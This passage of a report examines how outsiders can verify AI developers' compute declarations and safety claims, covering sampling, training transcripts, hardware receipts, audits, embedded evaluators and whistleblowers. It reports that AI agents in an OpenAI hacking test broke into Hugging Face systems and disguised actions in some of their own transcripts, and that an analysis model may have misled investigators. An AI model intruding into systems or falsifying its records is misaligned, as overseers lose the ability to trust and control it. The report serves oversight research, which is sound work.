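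The charges concern export controls, not compute declarations, but a similar trick could hide a training run. Inspectors who mistook replicas for real servers would believe the chips were where they belonged, when they were actually training a model somewhere else.

Inspectors don't have to test every server to catch this. If a share *f* of the servers is fake and an inspector tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

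1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 5 per cent of the servers are fake and an auditor tests servers at random. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a real server, so the chance that all 59 tests do so is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. Fifty-nine tests therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. In a large data centre, the total number of servers barely affects this result.

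The calculation assumes that the test always recognises a fake, for example by giving the server a computing task and checking the answer and the time taken. If the inspector only glances at each server and recognises one fake in ten, the chance of catching a fake with each glance falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of finding at least one in 59 glances is only about 26 per cent.

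| Share of servers that are fake | Working tests needed for a 95% chance | Glances needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |

A working test also avoids the low-prevalence effect, because an inspector's expectations don't affect whether a machine returns the right answer.

The number of tests inspectors need depends on how many missing chips would matter. If 5 per cent of the 16,000 chips in the example were secretly being used elsewhere, those 800 chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5 per cent is 5,000 chips, which could do the same work in about two months. Inspectors would need 373 tests instead of 59 to have the same chance of detecting 800 missing chips in the larger cluster as in the smaller one.

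Real servers also break down. If 1 per cent are broken on any given day, an inspector who tests 59 servers in a data centre whose owner made an honest declaration has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't work. Inspectors should therefore examine a server that fails the test more closely before anybody accuses the owner.

The sample must be random, and the inspector must choose it. If the owner learns in advance which servers the inspector will test, it can make sure that those are real. Sampling also covers only the servers on the list, so it can't reveal a data centre the developer never declared. Even a perfect inspection can't show what the chips were doing before the inspector arrived.

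### Re-running part of the training

A training transcript is meant to show what the chips did. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Developers already routinely save checkpoints during large runs so they can restart after a failure.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how a verifier could use a transcript to confirm which data produced a model, and therefore how much compute its training took. Repeating the entire run would be the obvious way, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power for its audits as all the developers together. The verifier therefore repeats only parts of it:

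1. The developer commits itself in advance to the random numbers that determine the model's starting point and the order of its data.
2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the verifier the transcript.
3. The verifier picks a segment of the run between two checkpoints, loads the first one and trains it on the data listed for that segment.
4. The verifier compares the result with the second checkpoint.

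The two versions won't match exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out calculations add up. The verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept, and faces the same trade-off between hits and false alarms as a human reviewer.

In the fictional case, the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and would have to explain how 4.4 trillion produced it. If it had spread the hidden training throughout the run, retraining almost any segment on only the listed data should produce a model noticeably different from the next checkpoint. If it had put all the hidden training into one segment, the model would probably have changed far more in that segment than in the others. Choi and colleagues compare the size of these changes as one of their checks.

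Repeating randomly chosen segments may take a lot of compute when only a few are false. If 5 per cent are false, then by the same sampling formula the verifier has to repeat 59 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. In a transcript with 1,000 segments, that would take 5.9 per cent of the original compute.

Choi and colleagues developed a test that takes little enough compute to use on every segment. They found that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer used the listed data in a segment, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should show a jump in how well the model predicts that data. The verifier can look for the jump with a small sample of the data, estimate how much of the data the developer left out, and repeat the training in full only for segments that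 look suspicious.

Their methods can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run, although strong guarantees sometimes require repeating a small fraction of the training. For the fictional model, 1.3 per cent is about 15 hours on the whole 16,000-chip cluster.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated these tests on small language models (GPT-2 and models from the Pythia series, including one with a billion parameters). The fictional model has 300 times as many parameters. The jump was clearer in the larger Pythia model than in one with 70 million parameters. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the test would work on a model trained on thousands of chips with several stages of reinforcement learning.

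Researchers first proposed training transcripts as a way to prove who owned a model, but others later showed that a false transcript could pass the original checks. This was possible because the person being checked could choose too much about the starting point and the data. The advance commitment in Choi and colleagues' scheme is meant to remove that freedom. They report that their methods catch all published attacks that would work at scale, but are "not provably robust", so someone could still discover a new attack.

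The methods would also miss a transcript that is false about only a few pieces of data. This is a serious weakness if an auditor wants to know whether a model was trained on instructions for making a weapon, but it matters much less for a compute declaration, because hiding a few documents hardly changes the total. To declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10^25, the developer would have to hide about 70 per cent of the training.

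Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle, because the verifier needs the training data and the model itself, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can trust the verifier to protect them, and leave verification without access to them for later research. Cryptography could in theory prove that a training run took place as described without repeating it, but existing methods are far too slow for large models.

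A transcript also can't reveal training runs that the developer doesn't declare. To detect these, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory, and that inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. The developer would have to provide transcripts that explained every saved copy, so an unexplained copy would indicate an undeclared run or a false transcript. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect enough to train a large model.

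Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the system would need. Governments may be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. The system could therefore detect only training runs too large for the untracked chips to handle.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can also rule out a hidden training run indirectly, through compute accounting. They add up the time a data centre's chips spent on other work and show that too little remains for such a run. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry where the data centre records its activities for inspectors to check.

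The fictional developer rented 16,000 chips for 60 days, or about 23 million chip-hours. It says it spent 15 days on training and 45 on serving customers. Suppose inspectors check the second claim against customers' records and can confirm only 4 million chip-hours of serving.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Total rented | 23.0 |
| Declared training run | 5.8 |
| Confirmed work for customers | 4.0 |
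| Unexplained | 13.3 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, 13.3 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had used them on the same model, the true total would be about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The accounts don't prove this, since the chips might have been idle or the records poor, but they show the inspectors how much the developer still has to explain.

The closer a declaration is to the European threshold, the less rented chip time inspectors can leave unexplained. The declared run is only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and the chips could make up that difference in about 1.3 million chip-hours. To rule out a false declaration, inspectors would therefore have to account for at least 94.5 per cent of the rented time, or more than 96 per cent if the chips could reach 60 per cent utilisation.

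Confirming the other uses of the chips is the hard part. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but they call this "a tall order". Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside signs such as electricity consumption. This would probably be difficult if the developer were trying to deceive them, but it might be feasible if the inspectors could temporarily see the code.

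A more promising option is to make hidden training impractical. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions mostly send out text. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre and keep monitoring it, but they would not need to see any code.

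Accounting for one data centre is of little use if the developer has another that nobody knows about. Training a model across several sites is becoming easier, so even data centres with 5,000 chips might need inspection. Erben and colleagues suggest that governments require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs. They also suggest that governments keep a map of large clusters based on public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Few companies have enough chips to train a frontier model, which makes this easier.

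Scher and Thiergart wrote about agreements between governments, which might use their intelligence services to cheat. They concluded that most of the methods they examined still needed years of research, but pointed out that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country has an easier task, because it can demand records, send inspectors and fine those who obstruct them.

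### Receipts from the hardware

Compute accounting would be much simpler if chips produced trustworthy records. A hardware receipt is a record of a chip's activity with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. An auditor could check the signature to confirm that the record came from the chip and had not been altered, so they would not have to trust the developer's copy.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. This processor would record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret key. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the key, and the chip could no longer produce valid signed records.

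The processors in a cluster could also combine their records into a single statement, such as that training a model took less than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would learn whether the model was below the threshold without seeing the exact total, the architecture or the data. This would remove much of the conflict between verification and trade secrets that makes training transcripts hard to use.

Chip makers already sell some of the parts, including processors with "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip is working on it and can confirm which software is running. But when Petrie and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025, confidential computing did not yet work for jobs that ran on several AI chips at once, as every large training run does. They are confident that some version of their design is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher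 and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

Auditors could trust a receipt only if its key stayed secret, because anyone who extracted the key from a chip could sign false records that auditors could not tell from genuine ones. The enclosures would therefore have to resist attackers with a great deal of money and time, and auditors would have to be sure that nobody had weakened them in the factory. Like other records kept on the chips, receipts would not cover chips without the extra hardware.

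Even perfect records of chip use would not settle every dispute about a declaration. If the records showed that a developer's chips performed 1.2 × 10^24 operations running an older model to generate synthetic data, a regulator would still have to decide whether those operations count toward the declared total.

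## Verifying safety documentation and evaluation reports

An auditor can recalculate a compute declaration, but no formula shows whether a model is safe to release. Most claims in safety documentation describe how a model behaved in tests or how a company manages risk. Whether a reviewer can check these claims depends on how precisely the developer wrote them and how much it lets the reviewer see.

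### What a reader can check from the page

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026), a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether a reader could validate developers' claims using only the information released alongside them. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility, and found only 21 per cent directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and readers' lack of access to something they would need to check the claim.

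Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and its sample is small. About 13 of the 61 claims passed, or 21 per cent. Even if the 61 were a random sample of all such claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 33 per cent. They also came from only 16 documents, so a few vague documents could have lowered the total. The 21 per cent doesn't measure honesty, because whether a claim can be verified is separate from whether it is true.

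In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule judged 38.1 per cent of the claims well supported and 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated. The two studies used different documents and standards, so their figures of 21 and 38 per cent are not directly comparable, but most claims fell short in both.

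### Reporting standards

Developers could fix many of these problems by publishing more detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help people misuse chemistry or biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Among other things, a report should give:

- the danger the test is about, the results that would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question with the model's response;
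- the number of questions, how graders marked them and how far the graders agreed;
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and what the testers did to get the best performance out of it;
- the average result, its margin of error, and a comparison with human performance;
- the conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

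Details of how a model was tested can change what a result means. A model tested only with its safeguards on may look less dangerous than it would be once users got around them. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a published benchmark but replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless the developer documents the changes. When details would be dangerous to publish, the developer should show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

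Checklists take effort to fill in, and developers have often ignored them. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, therefore built software that collects published results automatically. It traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. For example, it identifies "99.4 per cent on MATH" as accuracy on the advanced questions of the MATH-500 benchmark. It also flags missing test settings, measures how complete the documentation is, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and warns when two scores are not comparable.

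Ghosh and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers gave none. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. The software may sometimes have missed settings that were reported, so these figures probably overstate how much developers leave out.

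A guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the cards, advises non-specialists to treat a low share of documented fields as a sign that a model's claims are hard to verify. A high share doesn't show that the claims are true. McCaslin and colleagues likewise note that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the tests. A detailed report helps an auditor mainly because it contains more statements to check against the company's records.

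Auditors' own reports need similar detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template in which auditors justify their methods and state their assumptions, their limitations and the circumstances in which they worked.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "The model gives no meaningful help with growing dangerous bacteria." Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) recommends asking what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim.

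The claim doesn't specify who might receive the help, what they could do without it, or how much help would be "meaningful". When the reviewer asks, the developer replies that it had biology graduates in mind. It would consider the help meaningful if the share of them who could write a workable plan were more than 5 percentage points higher with the model than with an internet search.

The developer's evidence is that the model correctly answered 38 per cent of 150 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. This test is specific and repeatable, but it measures only what the model knows. A model with a low score might still be good at spotting mistakes in a graduate's plan.

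The developer therefore runs a trial with 200 biology graduates. Half of them, chosen at random, use the model with its safeguards off, and the other half have only the internet. Specialists then judge the plans without knowing which group each graduate was in. Twelve of the 100 graduates with the model write a workable plan, compared with 10 without it, and the developer reports "no significant difference".

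A reader can check that conclusion with a calculator. The difference is 2 percentage points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to +11 points. The trial is consistent with a model that doubles the graduates' success rate, so it doesn't support the developer's claim. With the same success rates, the developer would need about 835 people in each group to show that the increase was below 5 points.

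An accurate system card would read: "With safeguards off, version 4.2 raised the share of biology graduates who wrote a workable plan by 2 percentage points (95 per cent interval −7 to 11). This does not rule out an increase above our limit of 5 percentage points." This wording is less reassuring than the original, but another team could test it. Readers would still have to trust the developer that the trial took place.

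### Four levels of assurance

A reviewer needs access to the company to check whether a reported evaluation took place. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits, based on how much access the auditor gets, and list what an audit at each level should detect and what it would probably miss.

| Level | Length and access | Should detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; can query the model and see some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
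| 2: moderate | Months; samples of logs, internal safety arguments, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
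| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

These entries are judgements by Brundage and colleagues, not measurements. Nobody seems to have tested a level 2 audit by planting false claims in a company's records and counting how many the auditors found, so "moderate assurance" doesn't correspond to any known detection rate. The levels also depend on assumptions. At level 2, auditors assume the areas they sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them.

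Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4, the top two, could cost several million dollars a year. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

More access also helps auditors avoid drawing wrong conclusions about a company from an accurate audit of one model, which can happen even without deception. Developers run many models at once, and the public version might have strong safeguards while staff use a more capable one with weaker controls. A company can also make a safe system riskier after the audit by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter.

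### Reading the unredacted report

The smallest step beyond checking published text is letting a reviewer read what the developer redacted. METR has done this kind of review several times for Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions, then asked follow-up questions and obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. This exchange led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

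In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the people using it. METR published separate reviews of two versions of the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) published its opinion of another report's section on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, then updated that opinion to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

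METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on material from an earlier review, namely five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rest on unpublished evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check.

A reviewer with this material can find weak arguments and unjustified redactions. An invented test result would be much harder to find, because the company that might have invented it also answers the reviewer's questions. Carlisle found far more false data in medical trials when he had individual patients' records than when he didn't. METR reviewed the written reports, which is closer to Carlisle's work without those records.

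The reviews are also voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

### Examining logs and transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test run by OpenAI. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days in total. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits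 for running OpenAI's models.

The investigators had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back once to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in a draft. An auditor who receives one batch of logs and never returns would not have these chances to find out what was missing.

Even raw logs can be wrong. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small passages where an agent had disguised what it did. METR saw no large-scale tampering, but it warns that successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. Auditors of a developer's test results have to consider that the model, as well as the company, may have altered the record.

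OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. METR's remit did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report on the attack.

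### Re-running the tests

An auditor with access to the model can repeat the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the auditor repeats 200 of them chosen at random. If the report is accurate, the model should refuse about 194. Chance alone would bring the number below 189 only about once in 50 attempts, so the auditor challenges any result below 189.

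This rule will expose the false figure about 98 per cent of the time if the model's real refusal rate is 90 per cent, but only about 30 per cent of the time if the real rate is 95 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, the model answers two thirds more dangerous requests than the developer reported. Repeating a sample of tests therefore catches large exaggerations reliably but often misses small ones.

Failing to reproduce a developer's score does not prove deception either. Ghosh and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Different test settings can cause such gaps. The EvalEval Coalition asks developers to disclose settings such as how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and which version of the testing software they used. An auditor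 should match these settings before accusing a developer of deception.

The auditor also has to make sure that the developer supplies the same model the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures built from the two models' outputs. They also recommend secure test environments where the developer can't see the auditor's questions, since it could otherwise train later models to do well on them.

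An auditor who only repeats published tests can't find the ones a developer left out. To find those, the auditor needs the logs or someone who remembers running the tests. The published tests may also be faulty, as errors in well-known benchmarks have shown, and an auditor who repeats a faulty test will get the same wrong result.

Investigating a particular incident takes still more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases.

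### Signed test results

An auditor could rely on a signed record of a test instead of repeating it. Some processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that can run a program and sign a statement of what it ran. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a possible scheme in which the enclaves would issue a certificate identifying the exact system when an auditor finished testing, and a public registry would store it. A customer could later confirm that the answers they received came from the system the auditor had tested. Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about a model is true without revealing the model.

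According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined software that lets both sides of an evaluation keep their material secret inside such enclaves. The trial covered only small systems that were not in public use.

A signature can show that a certain test produced a certain score on a certain model, but not that the test was good or that the developer didn't run it 20 times and publish the best result. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 will typically be nearly 4 points better than the average. To prevent this, the hardware would have to sign a record of every run. More generally, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that verifiability can undermine accountability. They also point out that developers may be tempted to misrepresent their systems, and that outsiders'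 limited access makes this easier.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because staff may have been using a dangerous model inside the company for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which model testing doesn't reveal. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this kind of work, so it has a stake in the argument.

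In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Anthropic named Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture already had such business with Anthropic.

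On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with several other organisations.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

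- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anybody would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
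- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some.

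Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI show how a company can limit an audit even after letting the auditors in. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

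Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further restrictions. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

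Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing good assessors, but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, Apollo's project has features of a level 2 audit, within a narrow area that Apollo agreed with OpenAI. It could find mistakes and selective reporting in that area, but it wouldn't establish that the company had hidden nothing elsewhere. Apollo's right to describe what it could not examine is valuable because it lets readers see what the assurance doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

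### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can expose false claims that no document would reveal, for example by reporting that a developer stopped a test once its results began to look bad. In other industries, employees are among the main sources of information about fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for its 2024 global report. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audits 14 per cent and external audits 3 per cent. About half of the tips came from employees.

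The 3 per cent figure for external auditors is their share of discovered frauds, not of all frauds, and nobody knows how many remain hidden. Many of the cases involved employees stealing from their employers, often in amounts too small for an audit of the accounts to pick up. A false safety claim, by contrast, would benefit the company, so its managers would be less likely to welcome a tip, and employees who own shares would lose money if it were exposed. Still, employees expose more fraud elsewhere than any other source, and a system for checking AI developers would lose that source if employees had no safe way to talk to auditors.

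AI company staff may already have reason to be cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Employees who believe Balesni's account are less likely to volunteer information, whether or not the account is right.

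Interviews work better if the auditor chooses whom to speak to and the company doesn't learn who said what. Both protections are weaker if the company must approve employees in advance or confirm their statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. At their highest level of assurance, they add cash rewards for people who disclose undeclared computation. Rewards could also encourage false tips, so auditors would need to compare each tip with records or another witness's account.

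### AI tools as reviewers' aids

METR's investigators could not have read 1,300 very long transcripts in the time they had, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects there are others it didn't find.

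METR's choice of tool was also awkward, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. A model from another company might make different mistakes, just as a second human reader should be someone likely to make different mistakes from the first.

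When a tool flags a problem, it should cite the exact passage so that a person can read the original. Checking what the tool did not flag is harder. Suppose it clears 1,200 transcripts, and a person reads 100 of them at random and finds no problems. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 3 per cent of the cleared transcripts (roughly 3 divided by the number read), or about 35, could still contain problems. If only one transcript contained evidence of a serious incident, the person would probably miss it.

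A reviewer can also measure the tool's hit rate directly by adding transcripts with known problems before the analysis begins. If the tool finds 18 of 20, its hit rate for that kind of problem is about 90 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. Subtle deception would test the tool harder than obvious rule-breaking. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, auditors could not reliably recognise sabotaged research even with help from AI models.

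AI tools are easier to trust with mechanical consistency checks, such as comparing every figure in a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. For example, the abstract of the paper on Evaluation Cards mentions 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the introduction mentions 101,955 and 12. A tool could find both discrepancies immediately, and a person could confirm them in a minute. Neither affects the paper's conclusions, and most inconsistencies a tool finds in safety documentation will probably be just as harmless, so a reviewer will still have to work out which ones matter.
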